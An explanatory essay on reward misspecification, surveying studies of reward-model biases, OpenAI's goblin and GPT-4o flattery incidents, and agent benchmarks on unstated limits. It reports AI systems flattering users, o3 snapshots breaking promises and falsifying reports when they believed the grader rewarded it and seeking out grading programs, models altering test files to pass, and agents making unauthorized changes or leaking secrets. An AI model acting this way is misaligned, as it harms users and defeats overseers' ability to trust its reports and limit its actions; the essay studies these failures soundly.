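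Statisticians call the product *gd* omitted-variable bias, and *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives it for ordinary linear regression. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives its other name, Cochran's formula, and traces a special case to 1925. The formula is exact for linear regression but only a guide for the neural network that Tien and colleagues fitted to choices between runs. *Long Story Short* (2021) derives a more general version for flexible machine-learning models by comparing the estimates one would get with and without the hidden variable.

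An added concern can arise without an omission. The reward model for the spinning arm had access to everything that mattered and still rewarded speed.

### The right concern in the wrong form

Some feeding robots with a full view of the food failed in another way. They moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. One input to the reward model was the difference in position between spoon and mouth, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. The true reward used the absolute distance, which is smallest at the mouth. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from the front, where the two measures agree. The learned score followed the signed difference, so it kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth.

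The spoon's position matters to the patient and affects the learned score, but the score distorts what the patient wants. This error is neither an added nor an omitted concern, and distorted concepts like this make the distinction between the two harder to draw. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding because the main fault was in a relevant one.

Itch scratching failed for another reason. To count as a scratch, the tool had to touch the right spot, move a certain distance from the last point of contact and not press too hard. The reward model's inputs contained all of this information, but the model did not learn to combine it, even with more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and no irrelevant inputs. The robot performed much better once Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether it had scratched. A reward model can therefore omit a concern even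 when it has all the necessary information, if the concept is too hard to learn from the comparisons.

### Irrelevant features in language-model reward models

Developers of language models cannot delete irrelevant inputs so easily. A reward model's input is the whole answer, including its length, tone and layout.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such features by having a language model rewrite answers to contain more of one feature while changing as little else as possible. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. In the training data, people had only slightly preferred jargon, choosing the answer with it 54.4 percent of the time when the other answer had none. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices on the rewritten answers,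 but at +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

However, a preference for a surface feature is not always an added concern. Reward models strongly favoured answers formatted as lists, but so did the people, and the two disagreed only about 15 percent of the time.

The problem has persisted despite several attempts to fix it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. They padded correct answers to school mathematics problems and checked whether the reward models still ranked them above wrong answers. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, penalized length and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also gave lower scores to answers that began with an expression of uncertainty. When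 a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, it favoured the user's answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that looks for such preferences without a list of candidates chosen in advance. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, the method identified six suspicious patterns, including rewards for redundant elaboration, prestigious wording and putting numbers on uncertainty.

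Intervening inside a reward model can work much like removing a robot's irrelevant inputs. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated long answers from short ones, and subtracted it. This reduced the length bias with little loss of accuracy, and the same method worked for biases involving uncertainty and answer order. It failed for agreement with the user, because the model's internal signal for wrongly agreeing overlapped with its signal for rightly agreeing. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that suppressing style-related features inside six reward models raised their accuracy on hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

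Suppressing one feature can also make a system exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty had changed neither figure, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already favour answers that sound confident.

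They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a fix that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. Telling them apart requires training a model on the corrected score and checking what else changed in its answers. None of the 30 published studies of such fixes they surveyed includes enough information to rule out that the problem moved.

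Some of a reward model's weights do not come from the comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the model based on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". People care about both, so this is a misweighted concern rather than an added one.

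Most of these studies started from a feature and tested whether reward models responded to it. This method finds added concerns more easily than omitted ones, because anyone can put more jargon into an answer, but researchers have to think of a missing concern before they can test for it. So the long list of irrelevant features is weak evidence that additions are more common than omissions.

There is less work on omission. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, warn that leaving out any factor behind people's preferences will bias a language reward model, just as it biases a regression. Their experiment tests a related problem, in which two real concerns are hard to tell apart. They built training sets in which the better answer depended one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on following instructions. When the two qualities correlated at 0.6,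 the reward model correctly ranked 67.8 percent of similar new pairs, but only 59.7 percent of pairs in which one quality tended to come at the expense of the other. The correlation is 0.63 in the large public dataset they drew on.

A language model can also have the information it needs and not use it. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 language models as judges on a benchmark where the answer that looks better is worse. The judges agreed with human labels only 46 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A small classifier that used the judges' internal activity agreed 85 percent of the time, and still 69 percent after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. So the judges represented much of what made an answer good, but their verdicts tended to favor the answer that looked better. On two other tasks,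 where the judges scored one answer at a time and had no surface cue to exploit, using their internal activity gave no advantage.

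## Goblins and flattery: language models that learned correlates of approval

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often. It used goblins, gremlins and other small creatures as metaphors in answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the change to a reward the company had used in training, so we can follow an odd preference from a reward into a finished product.

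OpenAI found the problem partly by luck. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so the company began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52 percent. No routine test had detected the increase, and it did not look alarming at the time.

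Mentions of goblins jumped again with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that most of them appeared in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with standing instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per answer as the rest.

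The instructions explain only part of the difference. OpenAI had also trained the model in the Nerdy style by reinforcement learning, using a reward designed for that style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words. OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured these words in particular.

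The comparison suggests, but does not quite establish, that the reward contained an added concern. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI wanted playfulness. To isolate the effect of the word "goblin", one would have to replace it and leave the rest of the answer unchanged, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they added jargon to answers.

### How the goblins spread

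OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions as in samples with them. Reinforcement learning had changed the whole model, and nothing in the procedure confined the change to one personality.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. A reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers happen to contain a goblin. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more common, so goblins appear more often. Developers then fine-tune the model on some of its own answers, which makes it produce goblins even more readily.

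Reusing answers matters because an example doesn't include the reason it scored well. A goblin may have suited an answer written under the Nerdy instructions, but a model trained on that answer without the instructions learns only that good answers sometimes mention goblins. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many such examples. It also found unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

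The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to telling the model to stop mentioning goblins. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instructions for GPT-5.5 twice prohibited mentioning "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant.

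### A habit or a concern?

Even if the reward favoured goblins for their own sake, the model may not have cared about them. It may only have picked up a habit, which is a tendency to do a certain thing in certain circumstances regardless of the result, whereas a concern is directed at a result. Training can produce either, and they usually lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose a chatbot praises everything its users write, and one user tells it that praise annoys her and she prefers blunt criticism. If the praise is a habit, the chatbot will probably keep praising her. If the chatbot wants her approval, it will switch to blunt criticism. It may also look for other ways to please her, plan several steps ahead, or do worse at something else to win her over.

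Stubbornness can therefore be a sign of either a habit or a concern. A behaviour that continues after it has stopped achieving anything looks like a habit, whereas an agent with a concern keeps pursuing the same result and changes its methods when it has to. A beaver that ignores a silenced leak may well be concerned about the noise, but it is not concerned about leaks.

The goblins look like a habit by this standard. OpenAI does not describe a model that steered conversations towards folklore, got round the ban by describing goblins without naming them, or wrote worse code so that it could mention a gremlin. It does not report testing for these behaviours either. A researcher could offer the model two tasks, only one of which involved goblins, and see whether it gave anything up to get that one. The spread from goblins to trolls and pigeons might suggest a broader taste for odd creatures,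 but these creatures also all suit the same kind of joke.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Flattery is more likely to involve a concern, because a model can win approval in many ways. AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear enough that the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

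The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

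A small change in the balance between two rewards can reverse what a model learns. Let *P* be the primary reward, *T* the reward from the buttons, and *w* the share of the total that comes from the buttons:

$$R = (1 - w)\,P + w\,T$$

Suppose that making an answer more flattering loses one point on *P* and gains two on *T*. The total then changes by 2*w* − (1 − *w*), or 3*w* − 1. When the buttons have 30 percent of the weight, flattery lowers the total by a tenth of a point, so training discourages it. At 40 percent, flattery raises the total by a fifth of a point, so training encourages it. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights, but the example illustrates how a modest adjustment could have a visible effect.

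OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a comparison between a small number of users given the new version and other users suggested that people liked it. But such comparisons rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had just begun to reward, so they were unlikely to reveal that the feedback was misleading.

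Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. It now treats personality problems as a possible reason to block a release. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, reports that OpenAI also added a reward signal to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5.

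None of this shows whether GPT-4o wanted approval. OpenAI saw some cases in which the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse. We would expect this if the model wanted approval and used what it knew about users to get it, but also if it only had a habit of echoing users, since memory would give it more to echo.

### Wanting approval and neglecting the user's good

Flattery might come from an added concern for approval or an omitted concern for the user's good, but neither alone is enough to explain harmful flattery. An AI that gave no weight to the user's good would still need a reason to flatter, just as the care-home AI has no reason to install a camera that brings no gain. An AI that wanted approval but also cared enough about the user would flatter only when the flattery did no harm. It might overpraise a birthday poem, but it would not encourage someone to quit a job in anger.

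Harmful flattery therefore requires both a tendency to please people, whether from concern or habit, and too little weight on their good. The AI may still give the user's good some weight, and if it does, it should become less willing to flatter as the stakes rise.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in 500 simulated conversations. In each one, another language model played the user for five messages and adapted to the replies. In their example, a manager is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and wants help with a complaint. The manager suspects that the delay was deliberate but has no evidence. A good assistant would acknowledge the frustration without endorsing the accusation. Another language model scored the conversations, and it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another.

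The stakes ranged from hobbies to lost jobs and legal trouble, but they made almost no difference to how often the models were sycophantic. On average, the models were sycophantic in 46.5 percent of low-stakes conversations and 48.6 percent of high-stakes ones. We would expect this of systems that gave no weight to the user's good. But the simulated users also pushed harder when more was at stake, so the added pressure may have offset any added care. An experiment that raised the stakes while keeping the pressure constant would be more informative.

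### Flattery in 2026

Pulipaka and colleagues ran every conversation twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to put accuracy first. They used 390 conversations to measure sycophancy and the other 110 to test whether the models responded properly to users' feelings. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model failed.

| Model | Sycophantic: ordinary instructions | Sycophantic: accuracy first | Poor response to feelings: ordinary instructions | Poor response to feelings: accuracy first |
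|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 41.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 25.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 15.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 0.8 | 26.4 | 40.0 |

Flattery remains a problem, though Pulipaka and colleagues deliberately made the conversations difficult. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and when one of the models failed only one of them, they kept the version it failed. About two thirds of the failures under ordinary instructions were mild.

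The most common failure was abandoning a sound position because the user insisted, even though the user gave no new evidence. Of the sycophantic sentences the judging model quoted, 94 percent came after the assistant's first reply. These failures grew more common as the user kept pushing, whereas a verbal tic like the goblins would appear from the start. A concern for approval would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of giving in at the second or third objection.

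Every model became much less sycophantic when instructed to put accuracy first. This is evidence against a strong concern for the user's approval in particular, because an instruction can outweigh whatever makes these models flatter users. It isn't evidence against a concern for the approval of whoever gives the instructions or does the scoring, because a model with that concern would follow the instruction.

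The same instructions also made the models colder. Some of this change came from the instructions' call for a neutral tone, so Pulipaka and colleagues tried other wordings on a smaller set of conversations. A three-sentence instruction about accuracy made three of four models respond worse to feelings, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still did so for two of them. If those two models gave people's feelings independent weight, a request for accuracy should not have reduced it, so their kindness may be partly tied to agreement.

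The models can be both firm and warm when instructions spell out how. With longer instructions that asked for both, GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 8.2 percent of conversations and never mishandled the user's feelings. Pulipaka and colleagues had adjusted those instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

In everyday use, sycophancy is less common. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, and its breakdown by topic covered 37,657 of them. According to a passage from the study quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of guidance conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The simulated conversations also had far more sycophancy about family and friends than about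 science and technology. Personal matters involve fewer facts that a model can check and give it more opportunities to please the user.

Flattering advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI, which gave 63 percent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had used the AI than if they had not. Those who used it also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

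Conlon and Schwardmann think that people discounted the flattery and used the information that came with it. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed beforehand had expected the opposite. However, the decisions were impersonal, and the chats involved nothing like the anger or self-doubt that GPT-4o reinforced.

Participants found a more sycophantic version of the AI less useful and less enjoyable, so a model that wanted approval and understood its users would have little reason to flatter them more than current models do. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time.

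### Pleasing the grader

A language model goes through reinforcement learning on many tasks with different scoring systems. It might pick up a separate habit from each, or it might learn one concern that covers them all, which is to work out what the grader wants and provide it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* discusses how tricks learned on one task can carry over to others in this way.

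In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for such a concern by changing what models believed about their graders. They started with style choices that don't affect how a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and textbooks in which OpenAI's automatic grader preferred single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

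A model with a habit of using single quotation marks would use them equally often in both copies, while one that wanted to please the grader would switch. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, so the model could not just copy a description of what AI models did. They gave the leadership the opposite preference because a model trained only on the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shared it.

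If *R* is how often a model's code has some feature, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants it, leadership does not}) - R(\text{leadership wants it, grader does not})$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

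Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different stages of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence grew as training went on, whether the documents set it against the leadership, the users or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed comparatively little, so the later snapshots were not simply more responsive to anything they had read.

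The researchers next used the method to study honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish the job. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the job and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the reverse. An early snapshot's behavior varied less between the two conditions, with rates of 40 and 24 percent. Another task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

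The late snapshot kept its word mainly when it thought the grader wanted it to, much as the care-home AI takes down its cameras when it learns about the inspectors. It seems to have treated honesty largely as a means of getting approval. That would make honesty an omitted concern, or nearly so, and the grader's approval an added one. The snapshots also sometimes tried to find out what the grader wanted. In tests designed to reveal this tendency, they searched for the grading program or opened it in up to a third of runs, which is hard to explain as a verbal tic.

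There is some evidence that a narrow habit can broaden. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to produce two models that passed programming tests by altering the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on a choice between two equivalent ways of writing a list. For the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The fictional documents never mentioned altering test files, so both models had apparently learned more than how to do that, though to very different degrees.

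The evidence for a growing concern with the grader comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if it found no such concern in a new model, the model could still have it. The method also cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval for something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The second kind of model would lose interest in the grader once approval stopped serving its further goal, but the researchers did not put any model in that situation.

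## The unbroken vase: human concerns that nobody states and training rarely tests

The goblins and the flattery were visible in what the models wrote. An omitted concern is harder to notice, because nothing goes wrong until the AI has a reason to damage what people care about.

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path. The robot would leave the vase alone if it were out of the way, but if going around it takes even slightly longer, the robot will probably knock it over, because the vase has no effect on its reward.

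The designer could deduct points for breaking the vase. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues suggest that designers want the robot to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

One could instead penalize every change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop people from changing things. Penalizing only differences from how the room would look if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem, though suddenly doing nothing is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box. Penalizing the robot's power to do damage could lead it to smash the vase now so that it couldn't smash it later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test world for such side effects, based on the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban.

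### Why nobody mentions the vase

Someone who asks a colleague to fetch a box doesn't add "don't break the vase on the way", because the colleague already knows not to. Families choosing a care home ask about the food and the staff, but hardly any ask about cameras in the bathrooms, because they have never heard of a home that has them. Privacy in the bathroom is a tacit concern, one that people rarely state because it is rarely threatened.

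*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that unstated preferences are easy to forget because the world already satisfies them. People may notice some of them only after losing something. Nobody has to ask an employee to leave the oxygen in the air, and the same is true of more abstract concerns, such as staying conscious or not reliving the same hour over and over.

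### What comparisons cannot teach

Developers might learn people's unstated concerns from their choices instead of their instructions, but only when the options differ on those concerns. If two options respect privacy equally, a person's choice between them doesn't show how much they value privacy.

Suppose families compare plans drawn up by the care-home AI. Each plan has separate scores for how fast help arrives after a fall, how comfortable the residents are, and how much privacy they have. The families' true weights on these scores are 2, 1 and 5. None of the plans puts cameras in the bathrooms, so the privacy score is the same for all of them.

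| Comparison | Difference in speed | Difference in comfort | Difference in privacy | True difference in value | Families choosing the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Second | +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

For any two of these plans, the difference in score that enters the Bradley-Terry formula is

$$r(A) - r(B) = w_s\,\Delta s + w_c\,\Delta c + w_p \cdot 0$$

The second comparison gives speed a weight of 2, and the first then gives comfort a weight of 1. The formula would predict the same choices whether the weight on privacy were 5, 0 or −5, so asking a million more families about the same plans would not help determine it.

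Developers often add a penalty on large weights, to keep a model from fitting noise. If the penalty is 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, a privacy weight of 5 costs 0.25 and improves the fit by nothing, so the best privacy weight is exactly zero. (The penalty also shrinks the other two weights a little, which we can ignore here.)

Now the AI proposes a plan with cameras. Compared with the current plan, speed rises by 2, comfort stays the same and privacy falls by 1. The learned score rises by 4, so it predicts that 98 percent of families will prefer the new plan. The plan's value under the families' true weights falls by 1, and only 27 percent will prefer it.

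A real reward model is a neural network that starts from a pretrained language model, so its response to privacy need not start at zero. If privacy never varies in the training comparisons, they don't directly change that response, though training on other features may shift it by accident. This fits the two reward models that still scored love and freedom differently after training on the same preference data. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the general point that learned scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features linked by similar training comparisons.

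Varying the attribute is not enough either, if the people judging the plans fail to notice it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a judge's choice as

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in value that the judge would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η covers habits such as favouring whichever option comes first. Take two plans that differ only in the cameras, so that Δ is 5, and let η be zero. With full attention (β = 1), more than 99 percent of families choose the plan without cameras. If the plan mentions the cameras on page nine and β falls to 0.02, only 52.5 percent do. A standard reward model would conclude that the plans are almost equally good.

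Xing calls the first kind of near-tie "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden", and proves that votes alone are not enough to distinguish them. Inattention causes trouble when people overlook some things more than others. Equal inattention to everything would be harmless, since it would shrink all the weights together. Xing found a sign of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The votes contained cycles, larger than chance would produce, that no single score per chatbot can represent. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but so could differences in taste between voters.

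### Inferring a preference from an intact vase

A room that people have lived in contains evidence of what they care about that comparisons lack. Shah and colleagues imagine that Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room, and many of the easy routes would have broken the vase. It is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

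Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that Alice cares about the vase. If she cares, the vase will certainly survive her walk. If she doesn't, it has a 20 percent chance of surviving. Finding it intact raises the probability that she cares to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83 percent. If it survives three independent walks, the probability rises to over 99 percent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a pristine carpet beside a paved path, where the carpet's condition implies that people chose not to walk on it.

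The method that Shah and colleagues developed works with a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. It looks for the feature weights θ that make the present state of the room most probable, adding up all the ways Alice could have acted before the robot arrived:

$$p(\text{room now} \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{possible pasts}} p(\text{past, room now} \mid \theta)$$

The robot then acts on a combination of these weights and its instructions.

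In small simulated worlds, a robot that followed only its instructions walked through the vase, while one that used the inferred weights went round it. The method also did better than penalizing change. In a world with a moving toy train, a robot that tried to keep everything as it was immediately broke the train to stop it, but the robot with inferred weights left the train alone. In another world, the robot with inferred weights found two apples in a basket near some trees and harvested more, although nobody had given it a task.

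Repairing the omission sometimes introduced an added concern. Alice's likely routes crossed carpets, so the method gave a small reward for standing on carpets. In another world, someone had used a battery to keep the train running, and the method inferred that Alice wanted a working train but also that she disliked batteries. These mistakes did no harm in such simple worlds, but the learned score that rewarded a robot arm for speed contained the same kind of mistake.

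The method also failed to protect a vase that was nowhere near Alice's route. As in the care-home comparisons, nothing she did had put it at risk, so its survival was no evidence of whether she cared about it, and the robot walked through it on the way to its own goal. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes she might have taken past the vase, and spared it.

Shah and colleagues give oxygen as a more serious case. The air contains oxygen despite what people do, not because of it, so the method would not infer that anyone wants it there. They think this hardly matters for household robots but could matter for more capable systems. Their method also required a full description of how each world worked and a list of features written by hand, so a programmer had to think of vases in order to include "broken vases" as a feature.

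### Does human text fill the gap?

A language model's training text covers far more than one room. It includes etiquette guides, complaints, court cases and novels, and someone has probably written about most of the things that can go wrong in a care home.

How often people write about something is a poor guide to how common or important it is. Gordon and Van Durme named this problem reporting bias in their 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In roughly a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". They explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so people rarely mention breathing because everyone already knows that people breathe.

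The same habit can help a model learn tacit concerns, because people write about exceptions. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do break. Similarly, an angry review of a care home with cameras in the bathrooms shows that the reviewer expected privacy. Text is therefore likely to cover norms that people sometimes break. It is less likely to cover concerns that nobody has yet had the means to threaten, although philosophers and science fiction writers have imagined some of those threats.

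Earlier studies had found that small language models exaggerated the reporting bias in their training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large models overcame some of this bias.

Scale has helped less with images. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions in one enormous dataset describe where things are relative to each other. Larger models, more data and more languages did not by default produce skills that depend on information captions leave out, such as spatial reasoning and counting. Asking people to include this information in captions did help. Spatial reasoning is not a value, but developers could similarly ask people about concerns they would not think to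 mention.

Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main problem with everyday manners. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that language models predicted these norms better than nearly all individual people. But *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) finds that models underestimate how much societies differ, based on ratings of 15 behaviours in 10 situations by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. A model could therefore know American norms well and apply them in societies where they don't hold.

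### Agents and unstated limits

It is easier to recognize a norm when asked about it than to remember it in the middle of a job. Several benchmarks from 2026 give AI agents ordinary requests with unstated limits to test whether they remember norms while working.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on a simulated iPhone. In one of its 205 scenarios, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. The agent also has to switch the sound to mono so each person hears all of it. In other scenarios, a careless agent could delete files that have no backup or forward private comments to a supplier.

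The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of scenarios. Newer models were not always better: GPT-5 met every requirement in 44.9 percent, but its successor GPT-5.1 did so in only 20.5 percent. All of these models are now several generations old. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any scenario that every leading model passed, and the agents could not ask the user questions, so the scores probably understate how well the agents would do in ordinary use.

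*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test that counts AI agents' unauthorized changes. Each of its 201 office tasks comes with a list of permitted changes, and a program checks the agent's actions against it. For example, an agent that should reply to a customer about an outage may also add a comment to an internal record of the problem. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs. Most of these runs involved ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but made a change first 38.8 percent of the time. When the request was clear, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

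These figures depend on a strict definition of permission, and a thoughtful human assistant might also have added the comment. Counting only changes visible to people outside the organization lowers the overall rate from 15.2 to 7.6 percent.

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 110 tasks in nine simulated workplaces. In a typical task, a manager wants a meeting about an employee's departure, which is not yet public. An agent that puts the departure in the title of a shared calendar entry schedules the meeting but also reveals the secret. Each model attempted every task five times, and an attempt counted as safe if the agent did the job without harm or stopped to ask.

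GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts in 72.7 percent of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9.1 percent. Li and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed, so the percentages do not measure how often agents cause such harm in real offices. They are more useful for finding out why agents fail.

### Not knowing, not caring, and caring only where tested

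If an AI breaks the vase because it does not know that people care about vases, it needs information. If it knows this but gives it no weight, it needs training in which vases are at risk. If it gives vases weight only in the kinds of situation where training put them at risk, that training has to cover a wider range of situations.

Li and colleagues examined one unsafe attempt for every task a model failed. The table combines their categories and gives the number of tasks in each.

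| Reason for the failure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not find the decisive record | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Found a stated restriction but did not apply it | 15 | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| Stretched an approval too far | 6 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Had the facts but did not infer an unstated limit | 8 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| All failed tasks | 30 | 69 | 84 | 100 |

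The agents failed much more often by reading a restriction and going ahead anyway than by not finding the relevant record. This looks like knowing about a concern and giving it no weight. But an agent might give the restriction some weight and the user's request more, in which case the concern is misweighted. As with flattery, one could tell the two apart by raising the stakes while keeping the request the same.

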